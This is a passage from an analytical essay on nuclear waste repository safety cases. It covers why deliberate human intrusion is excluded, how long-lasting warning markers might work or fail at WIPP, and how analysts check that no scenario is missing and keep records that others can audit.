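From year 300 onwards, the two kinds of partial knowledge together have about a one in three chance. The members disagreed widely, so the exact shares mean little. For a technologically advanced society in the last period, their estimates of the chance of complete forgetting ranged from 5 to 80 per cent. But all four gave partial knowledge at least a 10 per cent chance in that society, and one gave it 60 per cent.

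### Why safety cases leave deliberate acts out

The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which is responsible for burying Sweden's spent reactor fuel, presents its main argument in *Handling of future human actions in the safety assessment SR-Can* (Morén, 2006). SKB argues that the society that benefits from nuclear power must provide a safe repository for the waste, but cannot be required to protect later societies from what they plan and do in full knowledge of the consequences. Morén applied this to malicious plans as well as benevolent ones.

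Wilmot, Wickham and Galson (1999) wrote in *Elements of a Regulatory Strategy for the Consideration of Future Human Actions*, a consultants' proposal to the Swedish regulator, that present society *cannot* protect future societies from such acts. Their claim differs slightly from Morén's, which is about what engineers owe rather than what they are able to do.

The claim about duty is most convincing when the people who decide also bear the risk. If a future government explains the danger to the public and then digs up the fuel to use in its reactors, it would be odd to hold today's engineers responsible for the miners' radiation doses. But if a gang steals some waste and contaminates a river, the people downstream never agreed to the risk and may never have heard of the repository. On Morén's reasoning, the present generation has no duty to protect them, because the thieves knew what they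 were doing. In Germany, *Treatment of Human Intrusion into a Repository for Radioactive Waste* (Beuth and Navarro, 2010) took the same view of war and terrorism, which it left to the "acting society".

One defence of this is that every society has to police its own criminals. But the present generation chose to put so much waste in one place. Morén accepted that possible exposure to large quantities is an inescapable consequence of that choice, and gave this as a reason for considering human intrusion at all. The same reason applies to intruders who know what they will find. However, the main alternative is to keep the waste at or near the surface, where thieves could reach it far more easily. Deep burial therefore already protects substantially against deliberate acts, even though the safety case does not count this protection.

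Governments may also have reasons to dig. SKB lists the use of spent fuel as a resource among the possible motives for intentional intrusion. At WIPP the attraction could be plutonium. In *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository*, Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016) put the projected amount at closure at about 12 tonnes. They were responding to a panel that had advised the DOE in 2015 to dilute another 34 tonnes from dismantled weapons and bury it there. To recover the plutonium, a state would have to mine it out of the salt and separate it chemically, which is difficult but not beyond a state that can build reactors. If it then made weapons, the people it threatened would have had no part in the decision to dig. Tracy and colleagues criticised the proposal for neglecting human intrusion, but they discussed only accidental drilling.

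A second argument for the exclusion is that nobody can predict the motives of deliberate intruders, but regulators couldn't predict the behaviour of drillers either. They dealt with that by specifying a borehole in the rules, and they could specify a deliberate excavation in the same way. SKB's analysis did find intentional impact "a much wider and more complicated field" than unintentional impact. But an engineer can calculate what comes up a shaft without knowing whether the miners want plutonium or potash, though their motive matters once they decide what to do with the material.

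The remaining argument is that no design can stop a capable and determined digger. This is probably true of a government with mining equipment and years to spare. But Beuth and Navarro thought protective measures could at most hinder or delay accidental intrusion, and they still recommended them. Great depth reduces the number of groups able to reach the waste, thicker containers are harder to drill through, and separate compartments limit how much waste one breach exposes. All of these would also hinder looters, and a design that stops a dozen looters is useful even if it can't stop an army.

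Only the argument from responsibility gives a good reason to treat deliberate intrusion differently from accidental intrusion, and it is much stronger when the intrusion is a public decision than when it is a theft. Unpredictable motives and the limits of design are not good reasons for the distinction.

### Archaeologists, treasure hunters and machines

The most familiar hard case is archaeologists who know that something is buried at a site but not what it is. Under the NEA's definition, they are inadvertent intruders. Hotzel and Wisbey found that other writers had proposed a separate class for intrusion out of curiosity in 1993, and that a book had proposed it again ten years later as a new idea, calling it "naive intrusion". The Boston team expected archaeologists with full knowledge of WIPP to dig there a quarter as often as if they knew only its location, but still about twelve times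 as often as if everyone had forgotten the site.

A dig can also change from accidental to deliberate while it is going on. The archaeologists may begin without knowing about the waste, find a steel drum, test the contents and carry on. Members of HIDRA, an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) project on human intrusion, discussed when an intruder should recognise something unusual and investigate it. Seitz, Kumano and colleagues (2016) report this discussion in *Role of Human Intrusion in Decision-Making for Radioactive Waste Disposal* but give no answer.

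Drillers could notice something unusual about a site without understanding it. Morén estimated that 1,000 years after burial, the temperature above a Swedish repository 500 metres down would rise by about 6°C for every 100 metres of depth, compared with 1.6°C normally. A driller could detect this with an ordinary thermometer, but might conclude that the site was a good place to extract heat. The WIPP rule avoids the problem by assuming that hitting the waste never makes drillers stop.

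Treasure hunters are hard to classify when they read the warnings but do not believe them. In the Boston team's "Buried Treasure, 2091", the diggers take the warnings for a trick. They have received the information but are not aware of the danger in any useful sense. It seems best to count them as inadvertent intruders. Otherwise a developer could exclude many future intruders from the assessment by leaving a notice at the site, however unconvincing.

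The Washington A team thought companies might take more risks with drilling machines, because radiation would not harm a machine as it would a crew. It also expected the people directing the machines to be overconfident about avoiding accidents. If such a machine drills into WIPP without supervision, the classification of the intrusion has to depend on the people who set the machine's route. If their map leaves out WIPP, the intrusion is plainly inadvertent. But if they know about WIPP and forget to tell the machine to avoid it, a definition based on knowledge would make the intrusion deliberate, although nobody meant it to happen.

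Hotzel and Wisbey dealt with this by separating intention from knowledge. They asked whether safety required the intrusion, whether the intruders meant to break the barrier, and whether they were "friendly". Unfriendly intruders either intend harm or ignore it while knowing that the local society does not want them there. Three of the eight possible combinations of answers are contradictory. The other five are recovery of the waste for safety reasons, a mistake made during necessary work, recovery for profit or authorised archaeology, malicious entry, and ordinary prospecting that hits the repository by chance. Under this scheme, the forgotten instruction to the machine counts as unintentional, regardless of who knew about the site.

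The scheme is clearer than the old pair of terms, although friendliness can admittedly be hard to judge. It was designed for planning markers and records, not for deciding what a safety case must include. But it gives malicious entry its own category, whereas the usual definitions group it with a government's decision to recover the waste.

### Practice in Sweden, Germany and the IAEA project

Wilmot and colleagues surveyed six countries outside Sweden and found that most recent rules on radioactive waste required developers to consider only inadvertent intrusion. American rules on other hazardous waste made no such distinction. The consultants proposed that Sweden follow the majority. SKB would first calculate how the repository performs without disruptive human actions, then illustrate accidental ones with separate calculations based on present activities in the region. Retrieving the waste,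 monitoring it after closure and adding more waste later would all count as intentional, so SKB could leave them out. They also wanted a public debate about how far decisions should rest on such speculative calculations.

SKB considered deliberate acts before excluding them. At a 1998 workshop, its experts listed five purposes for disturbing a repository, including sabotage and the recovery of fuel, and combined them with different states of society. They reasoned that considering the full range of motives first would help them understand unintentional intrusion. They then selected four kinds of society in which an unintentional disturbance was plausible. One was a prosperous society that had moved on to other energy sources and forgotten about nuclear waste.

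For direct intrusion, SKB then chose a borehole through a waste canister. Morén explained that anyone planning a mine or cavern at that depth would investigate the rock first and discover the repository, so the excavation would no longer be inadvertent. This is reasonable, but excluding deliberate acts then also excludes the largest excavations and leaves a narrow borehole, which would usually damage much less of the repository.

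Morén also acknowledged that, at the candidate sites, the only people who drill that deep are those investigating the rock for a repository. If analysts considered only present practices and only people who know nothing of the waste, they would have to conclude that no harmful intrusion will occur, but SKB still analysed the borehole.

German practice puts more emphasis on choosing the site and designing the repository. Beuth and Navarro recommended four stylised scenarios: exploratory drilling, a mine, underground heat extraction, and caverns for storing oil or gas. Developers would use them during this work, before the long-term safety assessment. They would assume that nobody intrudes inadvertently in the first 500 years, because German mining archives have lasted for hundreds of years and are still in use.

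A 2020 German ordinance requires repository developers to consider future human activities, mainly inadvertent intrusion, when they improve a design and test its robustness. In *Stress factor human activities*, Eckhardt (2021) searched more widely, using futures research, technical literature and science fiction, and produced 25 scenarios, including attacks aimed at the repository. Eckhardt found the distinction between intended and unintended activities often unclear and many details speculative, but thought the results could still help to improve a design.

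HIDRA, which began in 2013 and involved more than 20 countries, also left out deliberate acts. Its method was to choose a few intrusion scenarios at each stage of a project, look for ways to make them less likely or less harmful, change the design if necessary, and repeat. At a shallow site, for example, a thick enough cover keeps someone digging a basement from reaching the waste. A measure against intruders must not make the repository less safe in other respects.

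These scenarios are meant to improve a design, not to predict events, so scenarios of deliberate intrusion could be useful too. Engineers could ask how long a small group with stolen mining equipment would need to reach the first container, and whether a different seal would double that time. They would not need to estimate the probability of such an intrusion or decide who would be to blame.

### Security before closure

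Theft and sabotage are more pressing while a repository is open, because people can still reach the waste. HIDRA did not cover this period. Seitz and colleagues say the safety case should treat disruptions during operation as accident scenarios, and they list physical security at the site among the controls that continue for a time after closure. Repositories for spent fuel also need safeguards, which are inspections and records intended to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

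Safeguards may have to continue after closure, but monitoring a sealed repository could weaken the seals. Wilmot and colleagues suggested that the regulator issue separate guidance on this. None of the national rules in their survey mentioned safeguards specifically. Safeguards and security plans end when no institution is left to run them, and the safety case meant to cover the following millennia does not consider deliberate acts.

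### Reopening WIPP

The Boston team put the chance that somebody would reopen WIPP for more waste at 0.49. In their table of results, Hora and colleagues noted that reopening was "not considered to be inadvertent", so the performance assessment did not have to include it. They added the same note to underground weapons tests, which had a probability of about 0.10. Expansion is plausible, since the DOE has already proposed seven more panels before the site has closed.

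The note is accurate about the decision to reopen WIPP but not about the accident that might follow. The team worried that people building new rooms would tunnel or bore into the old ones by mistake, which Hora and colleagues themselves called "inadvertent intrusion" earlier in their report. The builders might not understand the hazard either. Compared with a future in which people knew both the location and the hazard, the team expected 1.7 times as many expansions if they knew only the location, 0.4 times as many if they had only a myth, and none if they had forgotten WIPP completely. Combined with the team's probabilities for each level of knowledge, these figures imply that people with partial knowledge account for about 15 per cent of the chance of reopening in the first 300 years, and for roughly half of it after that. By the NEA's definition, those who did not know the consequences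 would be inadvertent intruders.

Few expansions would break into the old waste, so the chance of a breach this way is only about 3 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for oil and gas drilling. The two accidents are about equally likely on the team's figures, but the assessment has to count breaches from drilling and can ignore those from expansion, because somebody had earlier decided to reopen the site.

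Excluding deliberate intrusion assigns responsibility for it to the people who knowingly open a repository rather than to those who filled it. That principle is defensible even if such intrusion is very likely, so the exclusion is not evidence that deliberate intrusion is unlikely. WIPP's exceedance curve could lie far below the legal limits even if a future government were almost certain to dig up the waste.

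## Warning markers that people may misread or be drawn to

Drillers who understand a warning marker may leave, as intended. If they drill anyway, the intrusion is deliberate rather than accidental, and the performance assessment no longer has to count it. In 1984, a task force studying repositories concluded that long-term communication was the main way to make intrusion less likely, according to EPA's *Passive Institutional Controls*. The 1985 standard requires markers at WIPP.

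For a marker to stop a driller, five things have to happen in order. The marker has to survive, and the driller has to find it, understand it, believe it and obey it. If each step has a 0.9 chance, given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The marker therefore fails about four times in ten. The EPA's drilling rule implied 5.3 hits on the waste in 10,000 years, so a marker that turned away 59 per cent of drillers would still leave about 2.2. Unlike a marker, great depth also hinders people who cannot read the warning.

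### What the markers panel proposed

Sandia gave the problem to thirteen experts in November 1991, a year late because money was short. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) includes the reports of the panel's two teams, which worked separately on the same questions. Team A included a linguist, an archaeologist and an astronomer who searched for extraterrestrial intelligence. Team B had a similar mix, plus an artist.

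Both teams wanted large earth banks around the area above the waste, with inscribed stones inside them and stone rooms holding fuller records. The messages would range from a simple statement that people had built something there to maps and scientific tables. Each would appear in several languages, and Team A wanted to leave a blank space where later people could add their own. With enough copies, the site could lose many of its parts and still be understood. Team A pointed out that about a third of Stonehenge's stones are missing, yet archaeologists can still reconstruct the design. The materials had to be cheap, and Team A suggested irregular blocks that would be awkward to reuse in other buildings.

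Both teams insisted on telling the truth, because they thought people had a right to it and because they expected readers to check. Team A rejected a warning that anyone who touched a stone would die, because the first visitor to touch one and survive would discredit the rest of the message. It also rejected a large radiation symbol, since a visitor with a detector would find nothing unusual at the surface. Team B wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste, because people who drilled inside a larger marked area and found nothing might stop believing the other warnings.

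The teams disagreed about how to convey danger without words. Team A proposed jagged banks around an empty centre, on the theory that people in every culture find certain kinds of places threatening. Team B preferred a plain, functional layout that would lead visitors to a granite structure in the middle, where they could read the details. Team B also relied more on picture stories, which Team A distrusted because we can recognise the animals in cave paintings without knowing what the painters meant. Both teams asked for tests on people from different cultures. Team A observed that its own members, all white and highly educated, did not represent even the United States.

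### Estimates for three steps out of five

Sandia asked for the probabilities that the markers would survive in recognisable form, that intruders would then interpret them correctly, and that people who had understood them would respond appropriately. Neither team estimated the third. Team A argued that anyone who understands the message and still drills is a deliberate intruder, so "our job is completed" once they understand. Team B said no message could be guaranteed to deter anyone.

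Trauth and colleagues assumed that people who knew about the waste and its dangers would leave it alone. This assumption follows the regulation, but it means they did not estimate how likely people are to believe a warning or obey it. The treasure hunters in "Buried Treasure, 2091", for example, do not believe the warning.

Multiplying Team B's agreed answers to the first two questions gives the chance that the markers survive and that people drilling for minerals understand them:

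| Technology compared with today | 500 years | 2,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Similar | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Less advanced | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Team A's six members separately estimated the chances that markers would survive and be correctly interpreted in a less advanced society 10,000 years from now. Multiplying each member's two estimates gives a combined chance of between 0.7 and 40 per cent. They disagreed mostly about interpretation, with estimates from 1 to 50 per cent, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for survival. All six thought markers more likely to last 10,000 years in a less advanced society than in a more advanced one, which might be able to clear the whole site. Team B thought the opposite.

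The bottom row of the table is the worrying one because it covers the kind of society the Southwest team feared most, one that can drill again but has forgotten about radioactivity.

### The case for leaving the site unmarked

Two of the four futures teams wanted planners to consider putting up no markers, because people can infer from a monument that somebody once thought the place important. Grave robbing is some evidence for this. Team A noted that museums and private collections are full of guardian figures taken from burial sites, where they failed to frighten off people who knew that the graves held valuables. Benford and colleagues opened their report with a fictional example in which a hungry band, fleeing its enemies, finds a pyramid carved with mushroom clouds and writhing people. The band makes spears from the objects lying around it, kills three deer and considers settling there.

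Whether a marker does more good than harm depends on who would otherwise come. Suppose that at a forgotten site people would drill into the waste D times by accident and archaeologists would dig A times. If a marker turns away a fraction e of the drillers but multiplies the digs by m, it reduces the total only if

e × D > (m − 1) × A

The Boston team expected archaeologists who fully understood the site to dig about 12 times as often as they would if everyone had forgotten it. If such a marker also stopped nine drillers in ten, it would reduce the total number of breaches as long as drilling was at least 12 times as common as digging. If the warning decayed into a myth, the team's figures imply that it would stop only about 40% of drillers and make digging about 50 times as common, so drilling would have to be more than 120 times as common as digging for the marker to help. Drilling may well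 be that common in a working oil field, but it may not be once the oil has gone, and by then the warning is also more likely to have become a myth. The formula counts every breach equally, but archaeologists who know about plutonium would presumably dig more carefully than a drilling crew.

Team B argued for marking the site mainly because mining and oil production were already taking place around WIPP, which makes the case strongest in the first few centuries. Team A added that the site will be noticeable even without markers, because the buried metal and radioactivity will be detectable and the ground will sink by at least half a foot as the salt settles. Future scientists will notice these signs and, without an explanation, may dig to find out what is there. This seems to me the best reply to the futures teams, because it means an unmarked site would puzzle people.

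Team A also accepted that a huge monument would attract people, and relied on that. It reasoned that later societies would have so many old inscriptions that nobody would bother to translate another one unless the site looked important. The team planned for the monument to draw curious scholars, who would read the inscriptions before anyone dug. This is more plausible than it would be at a tomb, because the waste is 655 metres down, too deep to reach on impulse.

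The panel's instructions allowed it to recommend having no markers, but it would still have had to design the best ones it could, because the standard required markers.

### What has happened to other markers

*As Permanent as Practicable* (Klein, Van Luik and Patterson, 2016), written by two DOE employees and one employee of a contractor, looks at how monuments have fared. By 2015 the marker at the Gnome test site had lost a plaque and had more than a dozen bullet holes. Near Chicago, vandals had damaged the granite markers over two buried research reactors and tried to alter one of the inscriptions, although the stones stand in a protected forest. Building a monument from cheap materials does not always protect it. In 2013 a construction company destroyed a large Mayan pyramid to get crushed rock.

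Klein and colleagues describe one success, in Japan, where old stones warn of tsunamis. The people of the small township of Aneyoshi survived the 2011 tsunami because they had heeded the stones and taught their meaning in school. Elsewhere many people ignored similar stones and relied on modern defences. The researchers concluded that a marker lasts only if a local community keeps its meaning alive, and proposed designing markers for 1,000 years instead of 10,000. Their examples are mostly of destruction, so we can't use them to estimate how often markers fail, but they show that damage can begin within decades.

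### Required, but not counted

In its 1996 application, the DOE claimed that markers, records and other passive controls would cut drilling to 1 per cent of the normal rate from 100 to 700 years after closure. The panel's estimates were less optimistic. Team A's figures give a 77 to 93 per cent chance that, 500 years after closure in a society like ours, the markers would survive and drillers would understand them. Team B's figures give 81 per cent. The comparison is not exact, because the panel did not assess archives or government ownership of the land.

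The EPA refused the credit in 1998. As Klein and colleagues report, its reason was that the DOE had not derived the figure from a formal elicitation of experts, as the agency had expected. It did not find that markers would fail. EPA also compared the results with and without the credit and found them much the same. The drilling rule explains why. At the 1996 rate, the expected number of hits in those 600 years is

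46.8 × 0.115 × 0.06 ≈ 0.32

so even near-perfect markers would only have lowered the total from 5.3 to 5.0. Under the forecasts of experts who expected oil and gas drilling to end within 300 to 500 years, the same markers would have prevented almost all of it. The value of a warning in the assessment therefore depended less on the warning than on when the analysts assumed that people would drill.

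The DOE still has to build the markers. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998) set four conditions of approval, one of which required the DOE to put up the markers as soon as possible after closure and to show that it could build what it had described. The DOE had said it might leave many details unsettled for up to a century after closure.

A regulator can therefore require a safeguard without letting it improve the risk estimate. This makes sense for a measure that may help but that nobody can test over the relevant period. WIPP has to meet the limits even if every marker fails, and the DOE can't use hopeful assumptions about future readers to excuse a weaker barrier. But a measure that doesn't affect the risk estimate gets little attention. According to Klein and colleagues, after the refusal the DOE turned to opening the site and never revisited its goal of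 10,000 years. They say parts of the plan are no longer feasible, because salt is unsuitable for the banks and no quarry can now produce granite blocks of the planned size.

### Warnings that change what they describe

A published account of how people might break into a repository can affect whether they do, because they may read it, whereas a forecast of groundwater flow has no effect on the groundwater. The probability of intrusion therefore depends partly on what the planners publish, and no single figure is correct for every possible message. A frightening forecast may turn out wrong because it persuades a government to keep guards at the site. After several centuries without an intrusion, later generations may decide that the danger was exaggerated.

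Team A's stone rooms would show maps of the shafts and disposal rooms, their depth, and the amount of each plutonium isotope. An engineer trying to seal a leak and someone who wanted the plutonium would both need all of this information. The panel did not have to weigh the benefit of helping the first against the risk of helping the second, because its task covered only accidental intrusion.

Archives can also be misread, but their keepers can revise them. *Information, conservation and retrieval* (Eng, Norberg and colleagues, 1996) reprinted a Nordic study that distinguished two ways of reaching future people. One is a direct message, such as a monument, which later readers may misunderstand as we misunderstand some runes. The other is a relay, in which each generation copies the records and hands them on. If every 25-year generation has a 99 per cent chance of doing so, the relay's chance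 of lasting 1,000 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. Over 10,000 years it is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. A monument doesn't need every generation to cooperate, so it makes sense to use both.

The Nordic study recommended keeping records on good paper and microfilm, which last for hundreds of years, rather than in digital storage. It also recommended an international archive, since borders will move, and suggested that a public right to information about buried hazards would outlast restrictions on land use. Both of Sandia's teams had wanted each site to display a map of the others, so that people who could no longer read one site's warning might recover its meaning from another.

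Several countries are still working out how long their markers and messages should last. In *When Nuclear Waste Becomes Archaeology*, Pescatore (2026) notes that safety assessments often assume people will have forgotten a repository within a few centuries of its closure. He also argues that the usual calculations stop too early. They estimate the dose to a driller or a farmer, but the material the drill brings up stays in the soil and water long afterwards, and people may have to manage it without knowing where it came from.

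## Checking that no scenario is missing and keeping a record others can audit

An assessment can only cover events that somebody has thought of. WIPP's computer model generates 10,000 futures for each set of site conditions, but all of them are built from the same few kinds of event. If the analysts had forgotten potash mining, none of the futures would include it. Repository programmes therefore work hard to list what might happen and to keep records that let other people look for gaps in the list.

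### From a long list to a few scenarios

The items on the list are features, events and processes, or FEPs. A feature is a part of the site or the repository, such as a shaft seal. An event, such as an earthquake, happens at a particular time, while a process, such as corrosion, may go on for centuries. *Scenario Development in Safety Assessment* (Kuhlman, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) traces the use of such lists to WIPP in the 1980s. Reactor engineers already had event trees and fault trees, diagrams that show how failures combine. Repository planners wanted an alternative because they knew less about the initial state of the rock and had to look much further ahead.

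A programme today often starts from an international list that the NEA published in 2000 and adapts it to its own rock and design. Comparing lists can reveal items that one team forgot. Analysts may also fill in an interaction matrix, a grid in which they record whether each item affects each of the others. This takes 12 × 11 = 132 judgements for 12 items and 39,800 for 200. The work is tedious, but it uncovers effects that a plain list doesn't show. For example, flowing groundwater can wash away some of the clay packed around a waste canister, and the thinner clay then lets more water through.

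Next the analysts screen the list. They can drop an item if it is too improbable, its effect would be too small, or the regulations exclude it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Scenario Development Methods and Practice* (2001), the report of a workshop in Madrid, adds that they can also drop items that don't apply to the site, and can fold an item into another with similar but worse effects. They should write down the reason each time.

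Screening items one at a time can miss their combined effect. If analysts drop 20 items because each would raise the release by less than 1 per cent, the 20 together might raise it by nearly 20 per cent, or by more if some reinforce each other. The Madrid report therefore advises analysts to look at how an item connects with the others before dropping it.

The analysts then combine the remaining items into scenarios. In the base scenario, the repository behaves as its designers intended. Each alternative scenario changes something important, such as the date when a seal fails. Kuhlman and colleagues also describe "what if" scenarios, which are very unlikely or impossible, such as several barriers failing early at the same time. A repository doesn't necessarily fail its assessment if the dose in one of these scenarios exceeds the limit, because analysts use them to find out how much the design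 can withstand.

### One item from list to decision

When flooding an oil reservoir with water is no longer profitable, some companies inject carbon dioxide instead. The gas thins the oil and pushes it towards the wells. If gas leaked from a well near WIPP, it might travel sideways through a layer of the mineral anhydrite within the salt and reach the waste.

The DOE considered this in its 1996 application and left it out of the calculation because it was not a current practice in the Delaware Basin. The EPA agreed in its proposed decision. Members of the public objected, and when EPA staff looked again they found a few carbon dioxide projects in the Texas part of the basin. They found none in the New Mexico part, but the criteria refer to the whole basin, so the DOE's reason no longer held.

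The EPA then calculated the possible effects of a leak. It deliberately made the test harsh by assuming that the cement around the well had decayed along its whole length, that the company kept injecting at constant pressure for a long time, and that the gas moved easily through the anhydrite. Even then, the gas was unlikely to reach the repository. Carbon dioxide injection stayed out of the assessment, but the reason was now that its effect would be negligible.

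The new reason is better than the old one because a practice that nobody uses today may be common in ten years, while the calculation holds as long as its assumptions about the rock and the wells do. The EPA likewise gave two reasons for leaving out solution mining for potash and natural gas storage in the salt. Nobody was known to do either in the basin, and the agency concluded that neither would change the result.

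One merit of the DOE's original reason was that anyone could refute it by finding a single project. If the DOE had written only that injection was "unimportant", the commenters would have had to dispute that judgment without knowing its basis.

### Air drilling and fluid injection

Public comments also led the EPA to examine air drilling, in which a crew clears the hole with compressed air instead of mud. In WIPP's model, pressure in the rooms can force extra solid waste up a borehole only if it exceeds about 8 megapascals, because the mud pushes back. Drilling mud is roughly 1.2 times as dense as water, so a column of it reaching down 655 metres exerts a pressure of

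1,200 × 9.8 × 655 ≈ 7.7 million pascals

or nearly 8 megapascals. A column of air exerts almost none, so a much lower pressure in the rooms could blow waste to the surface. The calculation nevertheless assumes mud, because crews in the basin rarely drilled through the salt with air and the criteria require analysts to assume present practice. This exclusion depends on the habits of drillers, so the DOE has to keep watching them.

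Commenters also raised fluid injection. Oil operators pump water underground to drive out more oil, or to get rid of the brine that comes up with it. A leaking well could push brine towards the waste through the same anhydrite layers that carbon dioxide might follow. The 1996 criteria let analysts ignore anything a company does after drilling a well in the distant future. They don't exempt existing wells and leases, so the DOE had to show that injection there would have too little effect to matter. The EPA accepted that it had shown this.

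Identical leaks are treated differently depending on when somebody drills the well, which is slightly odd. The exclusion of later wells is simply a rule, but the argument about existing wells depends on how brine behaves in rock, so a critic can challenge it with measurements.

### What "complete" can mean

*Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) reviewed 14 assessments and found no agreed test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Finland's nuclear regulator had raised the same concern about the repository at Olkiluoto. People who call a set complete may mean that it includes every possibility, that it includes every important one, or that whatever it omits adds little risk.

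Nobody can prove that a list includes every possibility, because that would require comparing it with a complete list, and if one existed the analysts would already be using it. With enough computing time, they can examine every combination of the items on their list, but this won't reveal which items are missing. A reviewer can prove the list incomplete by naming one omission. If the reviewer can't think of any, the list may be complete, or the reviewer may have the same blind spots as its authors.

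Comparing two lists gives a rough estimate of how many events both have missed. Suppose two teams work separately, one lists 40 events, the other lists 50, and 20 events appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's events. If it also found half of all possible events, the total is 100. The two lists together contain 70 different events, so about 30 are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate is too low when the teams tend to think of the same events. Repository programmes often start from the same international list, so agreement between their lists is rather weak evidence that the lists are complete.

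Covering every important scenario is a more realistic aim, but it requires a definition of "important". Tosoni and colleagues suggest including every scenario in which a barrier misses its performance target, such as a canister keeping some of its copper. They illustrate this with six possible loads on a canister, from 5 to 60 megapascals. The analysts simulate the heaviest load first and then lighter ones. Some copper survives the third load, 40 megapascals, and since a lighter load never does more damage, they can skip the remaining three. Tosoni and colleagues acknowledge that real repositories are less orderly, and that analysts may have trouble identifying all the targets. The method also assumes that the model includes everything that might damage the copper.

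The third meaning of "complete", that the omitted risk is small, works for events with a known frequency, because analysts can add up the probabilities of everything they have dropped and check that the total is low. They can't do this for an event nobody has thought of, but they can work out how serious it would have to be to change the verdict. WIPP's calculated releases are well below the limits, so an omitted event could change the verdict by itself only if it had roughly a 1 in 10 chance of releasing more than the whole allowance, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing more than ten times as much. People can discuss whether they might have overlooked anything that serious. A wide safety margin is useful partly because the verdict can still hold when the list is missing some events.

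### Nagra and the "unknown unknowns"

For Switzerland's planned repository, Nagra has examined more than a hundred scenarios covering the next million years. In Nagra's *"Risks" are the least of our concerns* (2026), its head of research and development, Olivier Leupin, says he worries more about "unknown unknowns", meaning things his team has failed to consider. Nagra's main response is to add barriers and then test the design with some of them missing. It reports that the repository would still be safe without the steel canisters, without the bentonite clay packed around them, or without the concrete lining of the tunnels.

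Removing one barrier at a time is a good way to deal with causes that nobody has foreseen. To calculate what happens without canisters, an engineer doesn't need to know whether they rusted, had bad welds or failed in some way nobody has imagined. But Nagra admits that the test is limited, because the design depends on the Opalinus Clay, the natural rock around the repository, and Nagra would have to rethink the whole concept without it. An unforeseen threat to that rock would be much more serious than the loss of a canister. The test also doesn't represent a borehole, which can pass through several barriers at once.

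Nagra also calculates the effects of events that its geologists have ruled out, such as a fissure that cuts through the repository and lets in large amounts of water. It has some reason not to rely entirely on their judgement. Nagra's *What black swans have to do with the deep geological repository* describes how its drillers expected in 1983 to reach crystalline bedrock 1,000 metres below Weiach, in northern Switzerland, and found sediments instead. Both articles are the developer's own accounts for the public, and they present the results more confidently than a regulator might.

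Röhlig and Eckhardt (2017) regard scenarios as a tool for dealing with gaps in knowledge that planners are aware of. They think scenarios cannot deal with the completely unexpected, and they recommend stable, uniform rock and a simple, robust design to guard against it.

Outsiders can also point out blind spots. Nagra welcomes such criticism but complains that anyone can assert a danger that nobody can disprove. Developers cannot investigate every such claim, so it is reasonable to ask critics to describe a mechanism or point to an example, as the commenters at WIPP did with carbon dioxide. Critics shouldn't also have to show that the danger is likely, because screening is meant to determine that.

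### Checking Washington B's arithmetic

Hora and colleagues wrote that their analysis of intrusion at WIPP "is incomplete and must remain so", but they printed enough of their working for a reader to repeat it. Washington B's figures contain the mistake already described, in which 0.272 replaced 0.068. Repeating the team's other calculations shows how far that mistake spread, and also reveals two further discrepancies:

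| Quantity | As printed | Recalculated from the team's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected boreholes per square mile, first 200 years | 0.544 | 0.136 |
| Chance of drilling at the site, years 200–500 | 0.049 | 0.21 |
| Chance that archaeologists or scientists reach the waste | 0.030 | about 0.2 |

In the 1991 report, the wrong average of 0.544 appears just below a table that uses 0.068 correctly. The error didn't affect Hora and colleagues' final estimate of a 1 per cent chance that gas drillers hit the waste. With the wrong average, that estimate would have been nearly 3 per cent.

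For the next 300 years, they multiplied the chance that the gas is still there, the chance that companies drill for it, and the chance that government control has lapsed:

0.728 × 0.334 × 0.2 ≈ 0.049

The 0.728 comes from the earlier mistake and should be 0.932. The 0.2 is the team's figure for a lapse of control in the first 200 years, although its figure for the later period is 0.67. With both changes, the result is

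0.932 × 0.334 × 0.67 ≈ 0.21

Hora and colleagues may have chosen 0.2 deliberately, because the team's later figure covers the whole period up to year 10,000 and control is more likely to last 500 years than that long. But they used the later period's probability of rising prices and did not explain the difference. With the recalculated figures, the chance that gas drillers hit the waste is about 2.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

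The discrepancy over archaeology is larger. If control lapses, the team's answers imply about 12 attempts to investigate the site between year 200 and year 10,000, each with an average chance of 3 per cent of reaching the waste. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

0.67 × (1 − 0.97¹²) ≈ 0.2

The printed 0.030 equals the average chance for a single attempt, and somebody may have copied it into the final table by mistake. The discrepancy did not affect the performance assessment, because the rules excluded anything more severe than drilling. It could matter to anyone designing markers, though, because archaeologists are three times as likely as gas drillers to reach the waste on the printed figures and about eight times as likely on the recalculated ones.

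### What a good record contains

A record that outsiders can check in this way needs at least the following:

- The question, in the words the experts heard, with every condition attached. Washington A's fourth member appeared to contradict himself because one condition was missing.
- The names of the experts, how the organisers chose them, and any stake they had in the result.
- Each expert's reasons. Three members of the Boston team sent figures for injection wells without any, so nobody can tell which figure to prefer.
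- Disagreements, shown as separate answers before anyone averages them.
- Everything the analysts left out, with a reason specific enough to refute, the name of the person who decided, and the date.
- The arithmetic, including the intermediate results and the source of each number.
- The events that would reopen a decision, such as the first crew near WIPP to drill through the salt with air.

The reasons for leaving things out are probably the hardest to record honestly. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency report, shortages of time and money often influence what analysts include, and analysts probably don't always say so. An entry reading "we had no model for this and no time to build one" would be embarrassing, but a reviewer would know from it exactly where to look.

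WIPP has a formal procedure for reopening decisions. Besides applying for recertification every five years, the DOE must tell the EPA about any significant change, planned or unplanned, from its latest application. The EPA can ask for more information at any time and can modify, suspend or revoke the certification. The procedure works best when each exclusion is recorded with the fact it depends on, because staff can then see which decisions a change affects.

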